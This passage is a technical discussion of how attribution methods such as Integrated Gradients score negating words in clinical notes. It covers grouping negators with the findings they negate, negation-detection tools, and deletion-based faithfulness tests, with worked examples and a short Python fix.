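Abbasi and colleagues used their pairs to test seven medical models that match images with text. Using 6,965 chest X-ray studies, they had each model choose the correct description of an X-ray from several options, once with negated wording and once with affirmative wording. All seven models were less accurate with the negated wording, even though both versions described the same clinical state. The test measured only the models' behaviour, so it does not show what score a negating word would have had.

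Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, measured both. They started with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model that often retrieved images of pleural effusion when prompted for images without it. They fine-tuned one version on matching images and prompts. For another, they added to each example a prompt and an image with the opposite meaning. They then used a gradient-based method to measure how much the negator contributed to the match between text and image.

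| Model | Attribution to the negator | Retrieval accuracy on negated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 0.107 | Starting point |
| Matching pairs | 0.112 | About 10% higher |
| Matching and opposite pairs | 0.127 | Nearly 15% higher |

Attribution and behaviour improved together, but not in proportion. Training on matching pairs produced a quarter of the total rise in attribution and about two-thirds of the gain in retrieval. Both versions also became slightly worse on prompts without negation. Vu and Sheshappanavar interpret the original score of 0.107 as a sign that "no" contributed little. The poor retrieval supports that conclusion better than the attribution does, because there is no reference for what score "no" should have in a model that handles negation well. The evidence is also limited to 70 test images, one finding, and attributions that appear to come from a single prompt.

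An older study shows that a low score can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019) trained a recurrent network, a type of model that mostly preceded transformers, to predict the main diagnosis from hospital records. They explained its predictions using Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 20 steps. In the discharge summary of a patient with diabetes, the diagnosis after the words "discharge diagnoses" received a high score, while a statement that the patient had "no family history" of diabetes received a low one.

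Kemp and colleagues attribute this result to the heading "discharge diagnoses", and don't claim that the model either understands negation or ignores it. A family history concerns relatives, so a good model would give the phrase little weight with or without "no". Changing the phrase to "a family history of diabetes" would have tested the effect of "no".

### How language models process "not"

Two 2026 studies of how large language models process negators internally support the idea that a negator affects the answer through other words. The models they studied generate text and had no clinical task, so the findings may not carry over to a BERT classifier.

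In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the negator, such as one asking for an animal that is an amphibian and one asking for an animal that is not. In Llama-3.1-8B, the position of the negated word held a clear signal of "not" by the fourth layer. Later layers combined this signal with the negated word, so that "not gas", for example, activated "solid". Scores for the input embeddings can still trace the effect back to "not", but scores for a deeper layer may assign it to the position of the negated word. A clinical developer who attributes to a deeper layer could therefore see a low score for "no" even though the model uses it.

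Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a similar route in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by swapping internal values between the runs for a question and its negated version. The direct path from the negating word to the position where the model forms its answer had little effect (1.3%). Most of the influence passed through other words, especially those that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of".

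The studies differ on what happens next. Zhou and colleagues found that the models mainly build a representation of the negated idea, which they saw evidence of in more than 80% of examples, and less often suppress the original idea. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris" for a city that is not the capital of Spain. The questions may explain part of the difference, since "gas" has natural opposites, unlike "the capital of Spain".

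Both studies also found that a model can respond to a negator and still answer incorrectly. In the amphibian study, adding the negator shifted the models' preference in the right direction in 95–98% of pairs, but the models preferred the correct answer on only 45–58% of the negated prompts. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions the models had answered correctly without negation. When the question was negated, the models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. In these failures, the internal changes that produce a different answer were still present but too weak.

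The same can happen in a clinical classifier. If the interaction in the two-word model were −1 instead of −3, "no" would score −0.5 and deleting it would raise the output from 1 to 2. Both results show that the model uses the word. But an output of 1 still favours "pneumothorax present", so the developer also has to check that the negation is strong enough to change the answer.

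## Grouping negating words with the findings they negate

Since Integrated Gradients divides one effect between "no" and "pneumothorax", a display is easier to interpret when it shows the two words as a negation-aware phrase with a single score. A developer can build such phrases in five steps:

1. Find the negator, here "no".
2. Find its scope, which here covers "pneumothorax" but not "effusion".
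3. Form a phrase from the negator and the finding in its scope.
4. Add the attribution scores of the words in the phrase.
5. Keep the separate word scores, so that a reader can look inside the phrase.

With the invented scores for the example note, the three baselines give these results:

| | Zero | [MASK] | [PAD] |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| pneumothorax | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
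| **no pneumothorax** | **−2.1** | **−1.3** | **−2.5** |

The sign of the attribution for "pneumothorax" depends on the baseline, but the phrase as a whole counts against a pneumothorax under all three baselines. The size of the phrase's attribution still varies by almost a factor of two.

Adding the scores also means that it doesn't matter how they are divided between the two words. In the three two-word models of the previous section, "no" scored −1.0, −1.5 or −2.0, but the phrase score is −1.0 every time. Interactions with words outside the phrase, such as "effusion", are still divided between the phrase and those words.

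But grouping follows the grammar of the note and does not show that the classifier combined the words. A model that ignores "no" can also give the phrase a score of −1.0. The developer still has to test the negator by editing the note, and it takes a separate test to find out whether phrase scores predict the effect of deleting phrases.

### Finding negators and their scope

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of negation: words such as "no" and "not", negating prefixes and suffixes, and words that are negative by meaning, such as "deny", "exclude" and "lack". A negation detector for clinical notes needs to cover all three, because "denies chest pain" rules out a symptom without containing "no" or "not".

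The simplest detectors search for negators from a list, often called a cue list. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite*, built one from earlier research, hospital notes and discussions with a linguist and a clinician. Nine of its expressions mark a finding as certainly absent, including "no", "without", "denies", "negative for" and "free of". Each expression has a direction. For example, "no evidence of" applies to the words after it, while other expressions apply to the words before them.

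NegEx adds rules for where a negation's scope ends. A spaCy version on PyPI, the Python package index, has separate lists for negators that come before a finding and those that come after it. A third list contains words that end the scope, such as "but", so in "no effusion but small pneumothorax" the negation does not apply to the pneumothorax. A fourth list contains pseudo-negations, which look like negators but do not negate the finding.

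A dependency parser instead uses grammar to link each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the link. In "no acute displaced rib fracture", "no" depends on "fracture" despite the three words in between. However, parsers are trained mostly on complete sentences, and clinical notes contain many fragments.

Trained detectors learn from notes in which people have marked the negations. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, fine-tuned three transformers on up to 4,200 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. They also gave three large language models ten examples each and had them remove the negated passages. They tested the models on 12 alert words, such as "pneumothorax" and "fracture", in 1,200 other reports. Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less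 is More*, trained a classifier on discharge summaries to label each finding as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or about someone other than the patient.

Both studies report F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the detector finds. The maximum score is 1, or 100 when written as a percentage.

| Method | What the test measured | Result |
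|---|---|---|
| Cue list with rules (Du and colleagues) | Whether 891 extracted pairs of expression and finding were correct | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT (Weng and colleagues) | Whether alert words were in a negated passage | F1 of 0.984 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat with ten examples (Weng and colleagues) | The same | F1 of 0.974 |
| Status classifier (Douglas and colleagues) | Whether findings labelled absent were absent | F1 of 96.5 |
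| Status classifier (Douglas and colleagues) | Whether findings labelled possible were possible | F1 of 85.1 |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 82% includes expressions of uncertainty as well as negation, and excludes negations that the rules missed. None of the three studies tested a dependency rule.

A high score in these tests also does not guarantee correct phrases. Douglas and colleagues' classifier can label a pneumothorax as absent without identifying the word that negates it, and the developer needs that word to add its score. Weng and colleagues asked the language models to name the words that triggered each removal, which would identify the negating words, but the study scored only the alert words.

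Phrase boundaries are another source of error. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested a RoBERTa model that extracts medical decisions from discharge summaries. The model found 48% of the passages when the text had to match exactly and 71% when a 50% overlap was enough. A wrong boundary changes a phrase's score by adding or omitting a word's score. In "no large pneumothorax", for instance, the phrase must include "large", because the radiologist has not excluded a small one.

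Negation detectors can also perform worse in a new hospital. *D-Neg* (Hammerla, Lücking and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier detectors do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on. Its detector combines a transformer with grammatical structure to address this. In the Taiwanese reports, about 14% of the negated passages used shorthand such as "(–) metastasis" or "Dense MCA sign: No". Gemma 4, one of the language models, found 97% of the alert words that were negated in ordinary sentences but only 82% of those negated in shorthand. Bio_ClinicalBERT found 99% and 97%, respectively.

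One reasonable design for a display uses a cue list to find the negator and its finding, and a trained classifier to check the finding's status. If the two disagree, the software can leave the words separate. The grouping should not depend on the attribution scores.

### The Padova algorithm, line by line

Aghababaei's thesis also includes code that groups negated phrases using spaCy's dependency parser. It works as follows:

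1. Parse the text and go through its words one at a time.
2. When a word has the label "neg", start a list with that word and its head.
3. Look at the other words that depend on the same head. Add any with the label "acomp", an adjective that completes a verb, or "prt", a particle such as "up" in "give up".
4. If the head has the label "auxpass", which marks the "is" in "is motivated", add the head's own head.
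5. Add up the scores of all the words on the list.
6. Write this sum onto every word on the list.

In "the abdomen is not tender", "not" depends on "is", and "tender" is an adjective that completes "is". The code therefore groups "is", "not" and "tender" into a sensible unit.

Whether it groups "no pneumothorax" depends on the parser's labels. An older version of Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for labelling grammar, labels both "not" and "no" as "neg". In "John saw no accidents", this label links "no" to "accidents". The scheme's English data does not give the label to "without" or "denies". SpaCy's English models use a different scheme, which normally labels "no" before a noun as "det", for determiner, like "the". The thesis shows the parser's label only for "not".

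The table lists the labels to expect under spaCy's scheme. The parser's output can differ, especially for fragments, so a developer should print `token.dep_` and `token.head` for sentences from the hospital's own notes.

| Text | Expected label | Words the code groups |
|---|---|---|
| The abdomen is not tender | "not": neg | is, not, tender |
| No pneumothorax | "no": det | None |
| Without pneumothorax | "without": prep (preposition) | None |
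| Patient denies chest pain | "denies": ROOT (main verb) | None |
| Negative for pneumothorax | "negative": ROOT or an adjective label | None |
| Pneumothorax is not seen | "not": neg | not, seen |
| Patient does not have a pneumothorax | "not": neg | not, have |

With these labels, the code would miss the negation in the example note and most of the common clinical negators. Even when it recognises "not", it often groups that word with a verb and leaves out the finding, because it never adds the verb's subject or object to the group. A clinical version would need its own list of negators and a rule that follows the links from each one to a medical finding.

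The journal-style article by Aghababaei and colleagues describes a different rule, which groups all words that share a head and have no dependants of their own. In "are not lazy", this joins "not" and "lazy", which both depend on "are". In "no pneumothorax", "no" depends on "pneumothorax", so the rule as described would not join them. A developer reproducing the method therefore has to specify whether they followed the article or the code.

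### The double count and a corrected rule

The last line of the code counts the combined score once for each word. Suppose a parser does label "no" as "neg", and that "no" scores −1.5 and "pneumothorax" +0.5. The code adds them to get −1.0 and then assigns −1.0 to both words, so their total becomes −2.0.

| | Original scores | Published code | One score per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | −1.5 | −1.0 | Part of the phrase |
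| pneumothorax | +0.5 | −1.0 | Part of the phrase |
| no pneumothorax | Not shown | Not shown | −1.0 |
| Total | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The displayed total is −2.0, although the model's output changed by −1.0. For a three-word phrase, such as "is not tender", the code counts the score three times.

If the scores are only used to colour the text, giving both words the same shade reasonably shows that they belong together. The error matters when someone adds or ranks the scores. To compare the explanations with passages that people had highlighted, the thesis adds the processed scores of the highlighted words. If the published function produced those scores, a highlighted "not lazy" counted twice as much as a single word with the same score. The effect on the results depends on how many highlights contained a negation, so it could be small.

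The surrounding code creates further problems for a clinical model. Before grouping, it adds an equal amount to every word so that the total matches F(x) instead of F(x) − F(x0). For the example note, that would spread the baseline logit of −1 over eight words and punctuation marks, so the full stop would receive −0.125. The grouping step then changes the total again. Afterwards, the code removes every score whose sign differs from that of the overall output and limits the rest to between −1 and 1. Those limits may suit a scale for agency, but two phrases with logit scores of −2.1 and −1.2 would both become −1.

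The correction is to store each phrase as one unit, with a list of its words and a single score:

```python
units = []
grouped = set()
for group in groups:          # word positions, no word in two groups
    units.append((group, sum(scores[i] for i in group)))
    grouped.update(group)
for i, score in enumerate(scores):
    if i not in grouped:
        units.append(([i], score))
```

The original word scores stay in `scores`, so the display can still show them on request. As with subword pieces, the total score should be the same before and after grouping.

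The code works correctly only if no word belongs to two groups, so the developer has to merge overlapping groups first, which the published code does not do. If two negators share a head, the first sum replaces the head's original score, and the second sum then includes that replacement. With scores of −1 for each negator and +0.5 for the head, the displayed scores add up to −3.5 instead of −1.5.

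### One negator with several findings

In "denies fever, chills or chest pain", "denies" negates three findings. Du and colleagues pair the negator with each finding separately in such lists. This works for labels, because all three findings can be labeled "absent", but copying the negator's attribution score to each finding would count the score three times.

Suppose "denies" scores −1.2, "fever" +0.3, "chills" +0.1 and "chest pain" −0.2, and the comma and "or" score 0. If the developer shows the whole list as one phrase, including "denies", it scores −1.0. The developer could also divide the score of "denies" among the findings, either equally or in proportion to the absolute value of each finding's own score.

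| | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Full copy to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| denies fever | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| denies chills | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| denies chest pain | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Total | −1.0 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

Both ways of dividing the score preserve the total, but they lead to different conclusions about whether fever or chills mattered more. Equal shares make sense only if "denies" affected the output equally through each finding, which is unlikely in a model that predicts heart attacks, where chest pain should matter far more than chills. Proportional shares make sense only if a finding's own score indicates how strongly it interacted with the negator. The two-word example gives little reason to believe this, since models with identical outputs on real text gave "pneumothorax" scores of 0, +0.5 and +1.0.

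The long phrase is the safer default because it assumes only that the negator applies to every finding in the list, which a reader can check in the text. However, it does not show which finding mattered most. To find out, the developer can rewrite the note as "denies fever or chills, reports chest pain" and measure the change in the output. Because this result comes from an edited note, the display should keep it separate from the attribution scores.

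Groups may need a maximum size, because a review of symptoms in a discharge summary can contain fifteen denied findings, and a single score for all of them explains little. For longer lists, the display could show "denies" as a separate unit linked to the findings it negates, without dividing its score among them.

### Pseudo-negation, uncertainty and distance

In "no increase in effusion", the negator applies to the increase, and the effusion is present. A cue list that pairs each negator with the next medical term would produce "no effusion" and reverse the meaning of the report.

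Grammar alone does not determine which words "no" negates. "No increase in effusion" and "no evidence of effusion" have almost the same structure, but "no" negates only the increase in the first and the effusion itself in the second. Grouping "no" with just the noun it modifies therefore works for the first phrase but misses "effusion" in the second. The software needs a list of nouns that extend the negation to the finding, such as "evidence" and "sign", and another of nouns that describe a change, such as "increase" and "progression".

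"Cannot rule out" is a negated exclusion, so it leaves the finding possible. Small differences in wording matter here, as Du and colleagues' categories show:

| Text | Status of the pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax ruled out | Certainly absent |
| Cannot exclude pneumothorax | Possible |
| Rule out pneumothorax | Neither stated nor denied; it is something to check |

The software should therefore match the longest expression first. If it matches "rule out" before "cannot rule out", it will assign the wrong status and leave out the score of "cannot". Once it has matched "cannot rule out", it can group the whole expression with the finding as one phrase, which the display labels "possible".

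Studies differ on where negation ends and uncertainty begins. Weng and colleagues treat "cannot be excluded" as a possible finding. But when a report states that there is no evidence of an infarct and suggests an MRI scan to exclude a very recent one, they mark both statements as negated, because neither should set off an alert. Du and colleagues have a separate category for findings that a clinician only wants to check. This finer division suits an explanation better, since a clinician would act differently on "ruled out" and "still to be checked". A developer who reuses a trained detector should find out which convention it was trained on.

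Detectors are also less reliable on uncertain findings. Douglas and colleagues' classifier often mistook possible and hypothetical findings for present ones. In the 1,200 test reports from Taiwan, only nine alert words appeared in uncertain statements that did not suggest disease, too few to judge performance on such statements.

When a finding is doubly negated, its phrase needs to include both negators. If a clinician writes that a patient "does not deny alcohol use", the phrase "deny alcohol use" alone would suggest the opposite. The Padova code would probably join "not" and "deny" but leave out "alcohol use". Findlay and Haug (2025), in *Negation in Universal Dependencies*, explain that standard grammatical annotation offers limited help because its negation features describe the form of individual words, not the meaning of the sentence, and annotators apply them inconsistently. They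 propose separate features for negated and doubly negated meaning. Until parsers provide these, a clinical developer can list the common combinations, such as "not deny" and "not without".

A phrase should be a list of word positions, which need not be adjacent, because some negators are far from their findings. In the English data of Universal Dependencies, a word labelled "neg" is on average only 1.4 positions from its head and precedes it in 97% of cases, but a radiologist may write "the pneumothorax seen on the previous film is no longer present". Here the phrase includes the scores of "no longer present" and "pneumothorax" but not those of "previous film". Including every word between the negator and the finding would attribute unrelated effects to the negation.

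### Fixed word sequences

Some researchers form phrases from neighbouring words without looking for negation. Lu, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application*, trained models on Chinese endoscopy reports from 1,271 patients to distinguish Crohn's disease from intestinal tuberculosis. They computed Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline and summed character scores to get word scores. They defined a phrase as a run of up to three words that all scored above the report's 90th percentile, then used statistical tests to select phrases whose scores differed between the two diseases.

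The method finds useful descriptions such as "linear ulcer" without a parser or a medical dictionary. But it can break up a negated phrase, because a word with a strongly negative score never passes the threshold. If "no" scores −1.5 and "pneumothorax" scores +0.5, only "pneumothorax" can enter a phrase. The method is most likely to separate a negating word from its finding when their scores have opposite signs, which is when a reader most needs to see them together.

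The published examples show how this could mislead. One selected phrase is "erosion and ulcer", but in both sample reports that Lu and colleagues print, these words appear side by side only in a list of things the endoscopist did not find. The first report uses a single Chinese negator for four findings, although the English translation repeats "no". The phrase could still be a sign of disease, since other reports may describe erosions and ulcers that were present, but the phrase alone does not show whether they were present or absent.

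The sequence method suits its original purpose of collecting candidate features from many reports for doctors to review. To explain a single note, a developer could first run the negation rules and then treat each negated phrase as one word when forming sequences.

### Merging words inside the model

All the grouping described so far happens after the classifier has run, so it changes the display but not the prediction. Other researchers merge or remove negated phrases before the model processes them.

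Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, worked on models that find objects in images from a description, such as "person without skateboard". These models often ignored the negator. Their method, NegToMe, uses a parser to find the negated phrase and replaces its token vectors with one weighted average. The negator counts twice as much as the other words, so "no pneumothorax" would become

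(2 × "no" + "pneumothorax") / 3

where each word stands for its vector. They also fine-tuned part of the model on a new dataset rich in negation. For one model, Grounding DINO, a standard measure of detection accuracy rose from 22.5 to 29.7 on descriptions of absent features. The gain comes from the whole procedure, including the new data, and none of the tests used clinical text.

If a hospital's classifier merged the vectors for a negating word and the finding it negates, Integrated Gradients could give the merged vector a single score, and the scores would still satisfy completeness. But they would explain the modified classifier, whose prediction for the same note could differ from the original's. Merging the vectors only while computing the explanation would be worse, because the classifier would receive vectors it was never trained on.

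Douglas and colleagues changed the input more drastically, deleting findings labelled absent or hypothetical from discharge summaries before their model predicted billing codes. Together with other filtering, this cut the median summary from 1,627 words to 353, while the main F1 score fell only from 59.6 to 58.8. Their system also expands each highlighted word in its explanations to the full medical term, so "heart" becomes "heart failure with preserved ejection fraction".

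Deleting ruled-out findings makes sense for billing, since hospitals do not bill for diseases a patient does not have. But it would remove "no pneumothorax", the clearest evidence in the note, from the pneumothorax classifier's input. The classifier could not distinguish a report that rules out the condition from one that never mentions it, and no attribution score could show what the radiologist had excluded.

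## Testing whether word and phrase scores match the model's behaviour

A phrase score of −2.1 for "no pneumothorax" implies that the phrase lowered the classifier's logit. A developer can check this by changing the note and rerunning the classifier. Researchers have standard tests of this kind for single words, but these tests need some adjustments for phrases and negation.

### Removing and keeping the highest-scoring words

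*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two measures that are now standard. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted class for text x, and let r be the highest-scoring words in x.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed. Low sufficiency means that those words alone give nearly the same prediction as the full text. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence rose after the removal of words whose scores marked them as supporting the prediction.

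Both measures depend on how many words r contains. A deletion curve shows the output as the developer removes more and more words, starting with the highest-scoring one. An insertion curve starts from a masked text and shows the output as the developer restores the words in the same order. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises a deletion curve as the average drop over K steps:

AOPC = (1/K) × Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without the top k words)]

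Suppose that the classifier gives the example note a probability of 0.98 for "absent", and that removing three words has these (invented) effects:

| Words removed | Probability of "absent" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0 |
| no | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| no, effusion | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| no, effusion, pleural | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The AOPC is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.60)/3 = 0.50. If the word "no" alone gives a probability of 0.78, its sufficiency is 0.20.

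An AOPC of 0.50 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also report the result for randomly ordered words. On film reviews, random orders had an average comprehensiveness of 0.058, while the best method, LIME, reached 0.187. LIME runs the model on many copies of a text with random words missing and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

In long notes, the choice of removal steps affects how clearly the average drop separates two methods. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and include the intact text as a sixth point in the average. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) instead removes tokens one at a time and averages over every removal. Suppose that four words in a 500-token note each account for a drop of 0.15, and that one method ranks them 1st to 4th while another ranks them 47th to 50th. Averaging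 over every removal gives the two methods similar scores of 0.598 and 0.543, while the percentage steps give 0.50 and 0.30.

Some tests count changed answers instead of measuring changes in probability. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and measures how often the predicted class changes. This would miss a word whose removal raises a clinical classifier's probability of pneumothorax from 0.02 to 0.40 without changing the predicted class, though most clinicians would want to know about it.

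### Separate curves for positive and negative scores

These formulas assume that removing a high-scoring word lowers the output. When the scores explain the logit for "pneumothorax present", "no" has a negative score, and removing it should raise the output.

Ranking words by absolute score can make correct scores fail a comprehensiveness test, because opposite effects can cancel. If one word raises the logit by 1.5 and another lowers it by 1.5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so comprehensiveness is 0. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) used Integrated Gradients on a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. They tested rankings by positive score and by absolute score, but neither isolates the words that counted against dementia.

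Zhou and colleagues removed positive and negative tokens in separate runs and combined the results:

AOPC = [Σᵢ (P(x) − P(x without the top i positive tokens)) + Σⱼ (P(x without the top j negative tokens) − P(x))] / (Kp + Kn)

P is the probability of the positive class, and Kp and Kn are the numbers of tokens with positive and negative scores. The combined figure weights each group by its size, so in a text with 90 positive tokens and 10 negative ones, the negative tokens get only 10% of the weight. Reporting the two curves separately is better for notes full of negated findings.

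The curves should also use logits. The model assigns "present" a probability of only 0.018 for the example note, so a positive curve based on probabilities would look flat no matter how good the scores were.

Separate curves still don't account for interactions between words. In the two-word model F = 2p − 3np, "pneumothorax" has a score of +0.5, but deleting it raises the output from −1 to 0. This would count as an error on the positive curve, although the score is the correct average gradient along the path. Deleting "no pneumothorax" as a unit raises the output by 1, which matches the phrase score of −1.

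### Deleting whole phrases

To test phrases, the developer ranks the displayed units (phrases and ungrouped words) and deletes each one whole. Deleting more text tends to change the output more, which favours long phrases, so the developer should compare each phrase with random stretches of the same number of tokens from the same note. Comparing a negated phrase with others, such as "no rib fracture", shows whether the model responds to the specific finding or to any negated finding.

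Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, developed a similar test for medical documents of up to 32,768 tokens. Their Masked Sampling Procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the document into blocks of ten tokens.
2. Mask each block with a probability of 10% and run the classifier.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, so that each block is missing from about 100 runs.
4. For each block, compare the average probability of the diagnosis in runs with and without the block.
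5. Compare the highest-ranking blocks with randomly chosen ones to get a p-value.

The masking procedure needs the same number of runs however long the document is. Two clinicians judged 1,200 blocks from hospital discharge summaries without knowing which method had selected each one. The procedure found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as an earlier method, Sampling and Occlusion, and ran up to 100 times faster. The clinicians' ratings are evidence that the blocks are plausible explanations, while the evidence that the model used them comes from the masking.

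Fixed blocks can separate a negator from its finding. In the paper's example, an MRI report contains the words "w/o organizing or drainable fluid collection, pseudocyst or abscess". The word "w/o" (without) is in one block and "abscess" is in another, so masking the first block leaves text that seems to report an abscess. A developer could avoid this separation by using negation-aware phrases as blocks and dividing only the remaining text by length.

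### Phrase scores and joint deletion effects

Rankings do not test the size or sign of a phrase score. For that, the developer can compare the score with the joint deletion effect:

joint deletion effect = F(x) − F(x without the phrase)

A positive value means that the phrase raised the output, as with attribution scores.

A phrase's summed Integrated Gradients score equals the change in the model's output when the phrase is deleted, provided the phrase does not interact with the rest of the note. The output is then a sum, F = G(phrase) + H(rest), and deleting the phrase changes only G. Integrated Gradients scores the two parts separately, and completeness applies to each, so the phrase's scores add up to the change in G. This requires the deletion to put the baseline's vectors in the phrase's positions. If the scores use a zero baseline and the test inserts [MASK], the two numbers can differ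 even without an interaction.

A third term in the model shows how an interaction breaks the agreement. Take the note "Chest tube in place, no pneumothorax". A chest tube drains air or fluid from around the lung, so a classifier may learn to associate it with a pneumothorax. Let c be 1 if the note mentions a chest tube and 0 otherwise:

F = 2p − 3np + c + 1.5pc

With all three present, F = 2 − 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. As in the two-word model, each score is the gradient averaged over the path, on which n, p and c all equal α:

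| Input | Gradient at α | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumothorax" (p) | 2 − 3α + 1.5α | +1.25 |
| "No" (n) | −3α | −1.50 |
| "Chest tube" (c) | 1 + 1.5α | +1.75 |
| Total | | +1.50 |

The phrase "no pneumothorax" scores 1.25 − 1.50 = −0.25, so it appears to count slightly against a pneumothorax. But deleting the phrase, which leaves only the chest tube, lowers the output by 0.5 to 1, a joint deletion effect of +0.5. In this note, the phrase raises the model's output for pneumothorax even though it rules one out.

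The signs differ because the phrase raises the output by 0.5 when the chest tube is mentioned and lowers it by 1 when it is not. The phrase score of −0.25 is halfway between these values because the tube appears gradually along the path. The score therefore includes only half of the 1.5 interaction between "pneumothorax" and "chest tube", while deletion removes all of it, which accounts for the gap of 0.75.

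A clinician who saw the −0.25 would probably conclude that the model had understood the negated finding but given it little weight. The joint deletion effect has the opposite sign, which shows a more serious fault. When the signs disagree, the display should at least mark the phrase, and the developer can look for the cause by deleting the phrase together with other parts of the note.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of mismatch for groups of any size. They call a method sensitive-n if, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the change in output when the group is removed. They proved that Integrated Gradients and the related methods they studied satisfy this for all group sizes only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture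 every interaction between features.

They therefore measured how closely the summed scores of a group of features correlate with the change in output when that group is removed. They used images and film reviews, and drew 100 random groups for each input and group size. Scores from deleting one feature at a time correlated best for very small groups, but their correlation fell as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients better captured the combined effects of many features.

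*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes a version of this test that removes whole segments of an image. Phrases are the natural counterpart in text. A developer could score phrases from several hundred notes, measure how much the logit changes when each whole phrase is deleted, and calculate the correlation between the scores and the changes, both overall and for negated phrases separately. The correlation would be perfect even if every change were twice the score, so the developer should also report how often the two have the same sign and the typical difference between them in logits.

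If a report rules out a pneumothorax twice, the developer should delete both mentions together and compare the effect with the sum of their phrase scores. Deleting only one may not change the output, because the other remains. Edin and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. No pair of scores can match every deletion, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1.

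### Removing, adding and rewording a negation

To test what the negator contributes, the developer needs pairs of notes that differ only in the negation, and must know in advance which way the model's output should change. Deleting the negator together with other words shows only their combined effect.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses such pairs for sentiment. One set pairs sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words with copies that omit that word. The limit is one because a second such word would still carry sentiment after the deletion. For the opposite test, the researchers added a short clause with a sentiment word to sentences that had none. The pairs check the test itself, because if scores and output changes do not correlate in ordinary text, either the scores are unfaithful or the test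 is too weak to detect faithfulness.

The same design works for negation if each note mentions the finding once and negates it once:

| Edit | Example | Expected logit for "present" | Expected phrase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the negator | "No pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax" | Rises | Rises |
| Insert a negator | "Pneumothorax" becomes "No pneumothorax" | Falls | Falls |
| Reword the negation | "No pneumothorax" becomes "Negative for pneumothorax" | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |
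| Negate something else | Add "No fever" | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

Completeness guarantees that the total of all scores changes by exactly as much as the logit if the baseline output stays the same. The test therefore has to check whether the change appears in the phrase's scores or in those of the rest of the note.

In the chest-tube model, removing "no" raises the output from 1.5 to 4.5. The score for "pneumothorax" becomes 2.75, and the score for "chest tube" stays at 1.75. The phrase score rises from −0.25 to 2.75, an increase of 3 that equals the change in output. The phrase score passes this test even though its sign disagreed with the effect of deleting the phrase's words together, so neither test can replace the other.

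Comparing the output with the phrase score also separates faults in the model from faults in the explanation:

| After removing the negator | Phrase score changes | Phrase score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Output changes | The scores reflect the negation | The change appears in other words |
| Output stays the same | Other words offset the change | The model ignores the negator, and the scores reflect this |

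In the bottom-right case, the scores accurately reflect a failure of the classifier. A developer who looked only at the scores might blame Integrated Gradients instead.

Rewording a negated phrase can reveal faults in the model or the explanation. If the logit is −4 with "no" and −1 with "negative for", the model handles one expression much better than the other. If the logits agree but the phrase scores differ widely, the explanation depends too much on the wording. The scores of individual words may differ considerably between the two versions, which is acceptable as long as the phrase score is stable.

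Removing a word shortens the note, which shifts the positions of later words and may change the baseline output. Replacing "no" with "small" avoids this if both are single tokens, although "small" may have an effect of its own.

### Unnatural text

The main objection to deletion tests is that they run the model on text unlike anything in its training data. The output may change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered.

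Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, see the problem in what determines the model's output on the altered text. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the change in output. But they imagine a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone [MASK], which the classifier never saw in training. Its output then depends largely on chance factors such as the random seed used in training, so a test based on that output does not measure what the model learned from data.

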